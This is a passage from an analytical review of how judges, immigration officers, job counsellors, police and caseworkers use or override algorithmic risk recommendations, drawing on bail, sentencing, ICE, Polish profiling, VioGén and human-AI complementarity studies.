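### How the rota of judges helps

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a setting where both problems are manageable, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges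 saw the scores in a short report, along with details the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer. They usually decided from this report alone, before a video hearing of less than five minutes.

The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so in principle they had no other aim that researchers could overlook. The selective labels problem was still severe. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether Angelova and colleagues assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant.

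They got a narrower answer from the court's rota. The court sat day and night with rotating judges, so a defendant's judge depended on the shift, not the case. Among people arrested at the same time and place, each judge therefore received a similar mix of defendants. This is called quasi-random assignment because the effect was much the same as drawing lots. The judges varied widely in leniency, with some releasing just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%.

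A made-up example shows why that variation is useful. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants, and 13% of those she releases commit misconduct. A second judge releases 90% and sees 14%, and a third releases 95% and sees 14.5%. Because all three receive the same mix of defendants, extending a line through their figures to a 100% release rate gives a misconduct rate of 15%. This is an estimate of the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released, including those the stricter judges jailed. Using the real data, Angelova and colleagues estimate this rate at 14.7%.

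They then repeated the exercise for only those defendants at or below a given risk score. The result is the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced by releasing exactly those people. For the defendants whom the algorithm did recommend releasing, it was 13.8%. By moving the cut-off up and down, they could compare each judge with an equally lenient version of the algorithm:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

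Equal leniency matters because a judge may override a recommendation simply to release more or fewer people. If she ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff for release, the difference is zero. A positive difference means she released riskier people and jailed safer ones.

### What the overrides achieved

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. After adjusting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The abstract of their published article, in the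 *Review of Economic Studies*, repeats the 90% figure and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

The raw figures support the same conclusion. Misconduct was about as common among the people whom lenient judges released as among those whom strict judges released. If judges jailed the riskiest defendants first, lenient judges would have released more risky people and seen more misconduct.

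The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. Each judge's figure is the net effect of all her departures from the algorithm's ranking, so a judge who did worse overall may still have made many good overrides. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be less than half.

Angelova and colleagues add that releasing everyone would have lowered the city's misconduct rate per person released from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. But the city released only 83% of defendants, and on these figures releasing the rest would have raised the total from about 5,000 cases of misconduct to about 5,600. Detention prevented some misconduct, but less than jailing the same number of people at random would have.

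### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges had lower misconduct rates than the algorithm. The standard error is 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero. But the differences between judges do not seem to be due to luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (the correlation was 0.64 after adjusting for noise).

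To find out what made some judges better, Angelova and colleagues split them into two groups. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This cutoff is generous, so the group is probably larger than the 10% of judges who truly did better. Even so, the high-skill judges beat the algorithm by 1.5 points on average, while the other judges did worse than it by 3.5.

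The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so they did not do better simply by deferring more. The two groups also did not differ detectably in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though with so few judges this is a rough estimate.

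Both groups also treated the information that the algorithm used, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used the rest of the report. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning noted by the pretrial officer, even though both predicted misconduct.

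Angelova and colleagues tested this explanation by modeling each group of judges, using the algorithm's inputs to predict whom they would release. The better judges made better decisions than the model of their group, so whatever else they took into account was helping. The weaker judges made worse decisions than their group's model, and would have done better by following their usual pattern and ignoring everything else in the file.

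Information from outside the file also distracted them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, presents this as a reaction to irrelevant information. The case that made Snow's child-welfare practitioners cautious at least resembled the one they were deciding, but the violent arrest involved someone unconnected to the later defendants, and usually someone a different judge had released. Across all the judges, the extra caution fell mostly on defendants with low risk scores, and mostly on non-white ones. It had gone by the fourth shift and did not detectably reduce misconduct.

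Angelova and colleagues think the pattern arose because the violent case was fresh in the judges' minds. Fear of blame could also explain it, since a judge who has just seen a colleague's decision end badly may want to avoid being blamed for a similar one.

Survey answers from 28 of the judges are consistent with the court records. The weaker judges said they put more weight on demographic facts, especially race, when deciding whether to set cash bail. The better ones said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

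When the better judges released people, they were also 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions than the weaker judges, who relied more on cash bail. Angelova and colleagues treat this as another sign that the better judges used information better. But if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of these judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from predicting risk more accurately. An agency that wanted to copy them would then need to pay for drug treatment as well as train its judges.

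### Sentencing in Virginia

Mistakes are harder to identify in sentencing than in the mid-Atlantic city's bail decisions, because sentencing judges have several aims, including punishment and deterrence, while the bail judges had only one lawful aim.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The tool recommended "diversion", an alternative to jail or prison, for defendants with low scores, but judges could ignore the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but detected no improvement in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

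In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These people were almost equally risky, so any difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Total incarceration did not change, because judges incarcerated high-scoring defendants more and low-scoring ones less. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges pick out dangerous people.

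Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 percentage points. Young defendants' sentences grew by 12% relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53% in the simulation.

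The 2024 article describes the choice in similar terms. Strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that it would have slightly increased reoffending, a tradeoff consistent with the legislature's main aim of keeping low-risk people out of prison. This estimate of reoffending assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as free people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for refusing some of the diversions, the true increase would be larger.

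The lack of gains might have two other explanations. Prison could cancel out the benefit of locking up the riskiest defendants if it made people more likely to offend later, but Stevenson and Doleac found that it made them less likely to offend for up to seven years after sentencing. The tool might also predict badly. It sorted many defendants by risk, but even the best model they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A judge who always followed such a tool would still be wrong about many individuals.

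Judges also seem to have lost interest in the Virginia tool over time. The same thing happened much faster in a large Texas county, where a new risk tool reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no longer than two months (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

### Mistakes or other aims?

Virginia judges who were lenient to young defendants were following a long legal tradition that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, so their leniency was not a prediction error. If the goals of sentencing include fair punishment, a judge can meet the rational benchmark while overriding a perfectly accurate risk score.

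This defence does not apply to all of the overrides. In the courts that relied most on the tool, judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores, and racial gaps in sentencing grew. No lawful aim explains this difference in leniency. Green and Chen's online participants treated risk scores in a similar way, but the judges were handing down real sentences.

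Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers, whatever the law says, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues' data allow a partial check. If judges predicted well but were lenient with the young, they would do as well as the algorithm when compared only on young defendants, and again when compared only on older ones. But in every group that Angelova and colleagues examined, by age, race, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges still did worse when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges may have had other aims, such as keeping parents with their children, which these comparisons would miss.

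Estimates of how much error remains depend on what researchers assume about judges' aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two studies of another set of bail decisions. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. They found that judges paid too much attention to the current charge and so often released high-risk people accused of something minor. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same decisions with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and concluded that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. This minimum comes from a different place and a different test, so it does not contradict the 90%, but it is safer to quote to somebody who doubts that judges care only about misconduct.

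### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Unlike the research above, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares the same judge's decisions with and without a tool. It describes its study as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to release people on a signature or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge also saw scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that relies on age and criminal history.

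Showing the judge the tool's advice in a randomly chosen half of cases gets round the selective labels problem. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, even though nobody knows the number. Suppose the judge releases 580 such people without the tool and 600 with it. The tool has then spared 20 such people from cash bail, and researchers can work this out without knowing how those who were not released would have behaved.

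Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool: cash bail; judge: release | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
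| Tool: release; judge: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 70% of the time without seeing them and 75% of the time after seeing them. Seeing the recommendations did not make the decisions detectably more accurate for any racial group or either sex. This is weak evidence about the quality of the judge's overrides, because the tool changed too few decisions to help or harm accuracy much.

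Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that the tool on its own would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. That looks like the reverse of the mid-Atlantic result. This judge may have been unusually good, or the results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues would have compared the judge with an equally lenient version of the tool, while the Wisconsin analysis used the recommendations as issued. The tool may therefore have ranked defendants quite well but done worse than the judge because the county had set its cut-off too strictly. In effect, the judge and the county differed in how they weighed a needless bail payment against a new crime.

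The trial covers one judge, and the data are incomplete. In their later journal article, Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as the trial's final findings.

### When the tool stopped recommending release

American judges often override risk tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this that judges do not rely on them too heavily. Immigration officers behave very differently from judges.

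US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2012 to recommend which migrants to detain while their cases proceed. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and made referrals much rarer, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measures the effect of the new recommendations by comparing decisions just before and just after the change, since the people ICE arrested did not suddenly become more dangerous.

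Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. If officers had been using their own judgment, they would have started to override the tool much more often, because it now recommended detaining people it would have recommended releasing a week earlier. But overrides rose only slightly. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

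Even before the change, ICE officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. Virginia's judges, by comparison, rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. The ICE officers' overrides of release recommendations did not protect migrants whom the tool had wrongly marked for detention, though an agency that looked only at those overrides would have seen vigorous human oversight.

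Hausman found that officers hardly adjusted when the tool's advice became less informative. He cannot tell how many of the decisions were wrong, because he does not know which detained migrants would have fled or offended. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that it had long reflected the government's enforcement policy more than any evidence about risk.

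Automation bias may explain the officers' behaviour, but they may also have correctly understood the new recommendations as an order from their employer to detain more people. Judges respond to recommendations too. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. But ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. After June 2017, an officer who thought a migrant was safe to release had to disagree with the software, and a supervisor was now more likely to reverse the decision.

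## Is accepting recommendations without checking a bias or a response to the job?

An ICE officer who accepted the software's recommendation had little to explain to anyone, and many officials are in a similar position. Checking a recommendation takes time, and an official who finds a mistake may gain nothing by correcting it. Accepting recommendations unchecked can therefore be a sensible response to the job, even when it harms the people whose cases the official decides. Evidence from courts and job centres suggests that incentives explain a good part of what officials do, though it rarely separates the effect of incentives from that of lack of time.

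### When checking pays

A purely self-interested official would check a recommendation when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the tool is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, L is the loss to the official if the mistake stands, and c is the cost of checking, which is mostly her time.

Suppose a tool errs in 5% of cases, and a full check takes 15 minutes and finds 60% of the errors. Then p × d is 0.03, and checking is worthwhile for her only if an uncorrected mistake would cause her more than 500 minutes of trouble, which is longer than a working day. A mistake that leads to a formal complaint might well cause that much, but L is an average that includes the mistakes nobody notices. If only one mistake in ten ever comes back to her, that one would have to cause about 12 working days of trouble to justify checking.

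The loss L that an official weighs differs from the loss to the citizen. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may fall months behind with the rent, but the official weighs this harm only if the claimant complains or the official cares. Many officials do care, and a conscientious one will have a larger L. But the rational benchmark counts the citizen's whole loss, so an official can follow her own rule perfectly and still fall well short of the benchmark.

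L also depends on the direction of the mistake. The caseworker has more to fear from a missed child than from a needless investigation, so she has much more reason to check a low score than a high one. Her agency might regard a missed child as four times as bad as a needless investigation, but she could easily act as if it were forty times worse.

### Forty cases in a day

The rule so far assumes that she always has another 15 minutes for a full check. Suppose she has 40 cases and 420 minutes. Accepting a recommendation takes 5 minutes, and a full check takes 15 more. Accepting all 40 recommendations would take 200 minutes. The remaining 220 minutes are enough for 14 checks, so 26 cases go unchecked however conscientious she is.

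With an error rate of 5%, the tool makes two mistakes on an average day.

| What she checks | Minutes needed | Mistakes found, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cases chosen at random | 410 | 0.42 |
| 14 cases in which the tool errs 12% of the time | 410 | about 1 |
| All 40 cases | 800 | 1.2 |

Choosing the right cases helps her nearly as much as a second caseworker would, but it is difficult. The 14 cases in the middle row contain 1.7 of the day's two mistakes, so to pick them she would need an unusually good sense of which cases the tool gets wrong. If she chose the cases most likely to embarrass her, or the families she instinctively distrusted, the tool's error rate among them might be only 3%. She would then find 0.25 mistakes a day, fewer than if she chose cases at random.

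The example also shows a problem with the definition of automation bias. In each of the 26 unchecked cases, a phone call might have turned up evidence against the tool, but the official did not have time to make all 26 calls. A researcher who looked at any single case could still say that the official followed the tool despite available evidence. To call the official biased, the researcher would have to show that she had time for more calls or spent her time on the wrong cases.

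### Kentucky's bail reform

If incentives matter, officials should change their decisions when L changes, even if the tool and the workload stay the same. Kentucky's 2011 bail reform comes close to a test of this.

Before the reform, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could also mention whether the state's checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a payment in exchange for release. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist did not change, so this explicit advice was based on a prediction that judges could already have heard from the officer.

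In the model that Albright uses to analyse the reform, a judge requires money bail when

m × M > q × D

where m is the chance of misconduct if the defendant goes free without it, M is the blame the judge would then face, q is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The blame is one-sided because, as McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025), only lenient mistakes are visible. If the recommendation merely told judges the risk level, their decisions should have stayed the same. If it allowed them to share the blame with the legislature, M should have fallen and more defendants should have avoided money bail.

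Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the reform, decisions without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. Those just below were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail before the reform and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. This increase of 6.2 points is large relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail.

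The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so a little of this change may come from the prediction. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

This is good evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own. The evidence that the effect comes from reduced blame is weaker, because Albright had no measure of blame. The direct support is anecdotal. Judges in New York, for example, said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Kentucky, lenient decisions rose by about 15 points even for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges must already have known that these people were low risk, so this rise can't have come from the law teaching them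 that a "moderate" risk was lower than they had thought. A sense of duty is harder to rule out, since some judges may have thought that they ought to follow a statute.

Neither duty nor political cover was strong enough to change most decisions. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never. Had every judge always followed it, the share of these defendants who got out before trial would have risen by 37 points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. (Many defendants pay their bail and go home, so a change in bail decisions has a smaller effect on releases.)

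Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which uses data on more than a million Kentucky cases, found that even this gain disappeared as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased, so the judges had some reason for their caution. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

The blame explanation does not easily account for the fading, because the statute still offered judges the same protection from blame. Perhaps they found that it protected them less than they had hoped once some of the people they released committed crimes. Or they may have paid attention to the new law for a while and then returned to old habits, which would be non-rational in the sense used here.

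Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on who can remove a judge from office. Voters elect judges in Kentucky, while the governor appoints them in New Jersey. Two successive New Jersey governors championed reform, and the state's jail population fell sharply after a bail law that included a risk tool. New Jersey changed many other things at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Judges before an election

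An election changes a judge's incentives for a few months, after which they largely return to what they were. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) uses this temporary change to study judges who decide bail with the help of a risk tool and face competitive partisan elections. Its online appendix describes 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017, and the other 38 were the comparison group. The tool recommended detention in a fifth of cases, and judges usually released about two-thirds of those defendants anyway.

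Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow the recommendation to detain. Soon afterwards they went back to releasing defendants at the usual rate. Self-interest easily explains this pattern. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice gives an opponent material for a campaign advertisement, and that matters less after the vote. Lack of time or skill is an unlikely explanation, because neither should change for 17 judges and then change back.

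Another possibility is that public scrutiny made the judges more careful, and that they followed the tool because it was often right. If so, misconduct should have fallen, but Angelova and colleagues found little change and conclude that scrutiny of this kind will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because a small fall in misconduct would be hard to detect with 17 judges. Suppose judges on the ballot jailed an extra 10% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining. That would change only 2% of all their decisions, and even if a third of those defendants would have committed misconduct, the overall rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

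### When only disagreement needs a reason

Some agencies ask officials for written reasons, or a supervisor's consent, when they override a tool but not when they accept its advice. This adds a cost, k, which the official pays only if a check reveals a mistake and she acts on it. She should then check when

p × d × (L − k) > c

If k is greater than L, checking is pointless for her no matter how often the tool is wrong, because she would not act on what she found.

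Counsellors in Polish job centres accepted almost every recommendation their software made. In 2014 the labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third fell into the lowest profile and got almost no help. The software drew eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Later counts were higher but still below 4%.

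Each term in the formula discouraged overrides. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and by December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Changing a profile required a typed justification, which could easily take as long as the interview, while accepting it required no reason. A message highlighted in green reminded the counsellor that the system recorded all changes. L was close to zero because unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, some did not know that they had a profile, and nobody could appeal against one.

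The Polish researcher Jędrzej Niklas, in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, also attributes the low override rate to lack of time and fear of repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. The Polish counsellors seem a fair example, since they usually accepted the profiles even though 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

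The 0.58% figure also understates how much the counsellors intervened. Almost half of them (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. They could also influence the result without an override, by choosing how to record an answer. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if it was hygiene. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the automatic score. Counsellors did not have to give a written reason for these choices, and the ministry's count of overrides did not include them. The rule may therefore have led some counsellors to act on their disagreement during the interview, where nobody could review it, instead of recording it.

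Having to give a reason does not by itself deter people from overriding a recommendation. Kentucky's judges also had to give one, and they overrode their tool most of the time. But they only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", over the telephone, and they did not answer to the pretrial officer who wrote them down. They also had strong views of their own and a lot to lose from a release that went wrong. The Polish counsellors had to give their reasons in writing to a ministry that had introduced the tool partly because it distrusted their judgment.

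An agency can reasonably make overrides take some effort. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than their algorithm, so an agency might require a written reason, which can discourage overrides made on a whim and gives a supervisor something to review. But the same requirement deters officials according to their personal stake in the decision rather than the strength of their evidence. A counsellor who is nearly certain that a profile is wrong, but will never hear of it again, may decide that an override isn't worth ten minutes of typing. A judge who has weak evidence but faces an election will readily write a reason for jailing someone.

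### Spain's police tool

Low stakes cannot fully explain high acceptance rates, because Spanish police accept most of a tool's scores in cases where a mistake can be fatal. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers in a system called VioGén. The system returns a risk level, which helps determine how much protection she receives. Officers learn in training that they may overrule it. Spanish officials told The New York Times that the police accept the score about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, gives the same percentage, which probably comes from the same official statistics.

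Officers have mixed incentives to check low scores. An officer who accepts a low score has good reason to regret not checking it if the woman later dies. But L is the loss to an official who followed the tool, and the score may protect the officer at an inquiry, as Kentucky's law protected judges. An officer who lowers a score has no such protection if the woman is harmed. Self-interest should therefore make officers more willing to raise scores than to lower them. The 95% figure does not separate raised scores from lowered ones, so it cannot confirm this.

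It also does not show whether officers accept too many scores. The New York Times found that, in a judicial review of 98 homicides, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. How alarming this is depends on what share of all the women assessed receive those ratings. If 85% did, women with low ratings would be underrepresented among the dead, and the ratings would be useful to officers. The interior ministry's figures are consistent with that, since 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. But even 8% seems high enough to justify checking the negligible ratings.

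Spain's government announced a major overhaul of its domestic violence system in January 2025, as reported in the New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, the new version drops the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk", so officers can no longer accept a score that seems to leave nothing to check. The new police protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción no 1 2025 de la SES* (2025), also provides for alerting judges and prosecutors to cases that could turn lethal. Neither change gives officers more time, and police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22% more than the year before.

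### Why people miss rare errors

So far d, the chance that a check reveals a mistake, has been fixed at 60%. In practice it probably falls as mistakes become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

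Part of the effect is rational. Suppose the caseworker calls a school and hears something that is 30 times as likely if the tool is wrong about the family as if it is right. If the tool errs in 5% of cases, the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 19 and rise to 30 to 19, so it is probably wrong (61%). If the tool errs in 1% of cases, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 30 to 99, so it is probably right (77%). An official who weighs evidence correctly needs more of it to contradict a better tool, so she will let through a larger share of that tool's mistakes.

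The rest comes from how people search. Someone who has looked at many images and found nothing gives up sooner on each new one. This saves effort and may be a reasonable habit in general, but she then misses evidence that would have convinced her. The baggage experiment involved short visual searches, so the size of the effect in casework is unknown.

Suppose a better tool cuts the error rate from 5% to 1% for the caseworker with 40 families a day, and she now catches 40% of the mistakes in the cases she checks, down from 60%. If she checks 14 cases a day at random, she will find one mistake about every 18 working days. The families are still much better off, because uncorrected mistakes fall from about 1.6 a day to 0.3. But she now has little evidence that checking achieves anything, and her checks give little protection to an agency that relies on her to catch the remaining mistakes.

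Her skill may decline too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make reliance on a tool socially and cognitively rational. The article also describes experiments in which people who received direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. If this also happens in offices, an official who sensibly skips checks to save time this month lowers d for next year, and could eventually lose the ability to check.

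### Bias, scarce time or self-interest?

The election study is the clearest evidence for self-interest, because the judges' incentives changed while their training and caseloads presumably did not. Kentucky's reform is weaker evidence for it, since judges may have obeyed the law out of duty, and their return to old ways looks more like habit. The prevalence effect mainly reflects bounded rationality, because people ration their attention according to how often it has been useful, and they can do so without stereotypes or fear of blame. An acceptance rate alone, such as Spain's, does not favour any of the three explanations.

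Poland's counsellors had too little time to check recommendations and almost nothing to gain from overriding them. Either reason would have been enough to keep overrides rare. Stereotypes may also have mattered, particularly in the answers counsellors ticked for homeless people. The ministry could have learned which cause was strongest by giving counsellors in some offices half an hour per interview and dropping the written justification for overrides in others. If self-interest was the main cause, the longer interviews would have produced better notes but hardly any more overrides.

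## Can officials and an algorithm decide better together than either alone?

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have decided better by following their algorithm's ranking, and Poland's job counsellors rarely overrode their software. Child protection workers have a better record. In a randomised trial in one Colorado county, children made fewer hospital visits for injuries when the team screening reports about them could see a risk score. In Pennsylvania, workers disregarded many scores that were wrong because of a software fault. It is less clear that either group did better than its tool would have done alone. In recordings from another Colorado county, workers ignored a similar score or explained it away.

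### The average result

A tool can help an official without achieving complementarity if she decides better with it than without it, but still worse than the tool would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two in combination. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

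An official who uses an algorithmic tool can decide better than she would alone but worse than the tool would alone. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases the tool is right in 80, the official is right in 70, and both are right in 60. They disagree in 30 cases, and the tool is right in 20 of those. If the official picks the right answer in 60% of disagreements, whether it was hers or the tool's, she corrects 6 of the tool's mistakes but rejects 8 of its correct recommendations. Together they get 78 cases right, which is better than her 70 but worse than the tool's 80. If she picks the right answer in 70% of disagreements, they get 81 right, more than either would alone.

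Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions under which people and a tool decide better together than either does alone. These conditions depend on how well each party's errors are corrected. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a tool that performs much better than its users can discourage them from correcting it. People and the tool could still do better together despite some automation bias, provided that they tended to err on different cases.

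The average in the 2024 analysis combines two very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one group's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The bail judges seem to fit this pattern, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

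The same researchers have since built a review that AI agents carry out and update. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and reports a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Results tended to be better when people and the AI did different parts of the job. The review leaves out simple predictive models, so it is only indirect evidence about risk scores.

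Most of the 2024 experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when she opens or closes a case, and combinations of people and AI did worst on those tasks. But participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the set-ups may not resemble how people use AI outside the laboratory. Child protection is one area where the law rules out full automation, and they also point out that in such areas it makes sense to compare a combination with people alone.

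### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a large, unnamed Colorado county. Its hotline sends most reports of suspected abuse or neglect to one of three or four teams, which meet every weekday morning. Each team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family's records while another takes notes. The team then decides whether to send an investigator, which it does for about 30% of reports.

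The tool estimated each child's chance of entering foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection, and showed it as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. The model did not use the new allegation, whose text never reached the state's servers. Workers could look up nearly everything it did use, so the score mostly saved them from adding up a long history themselves.
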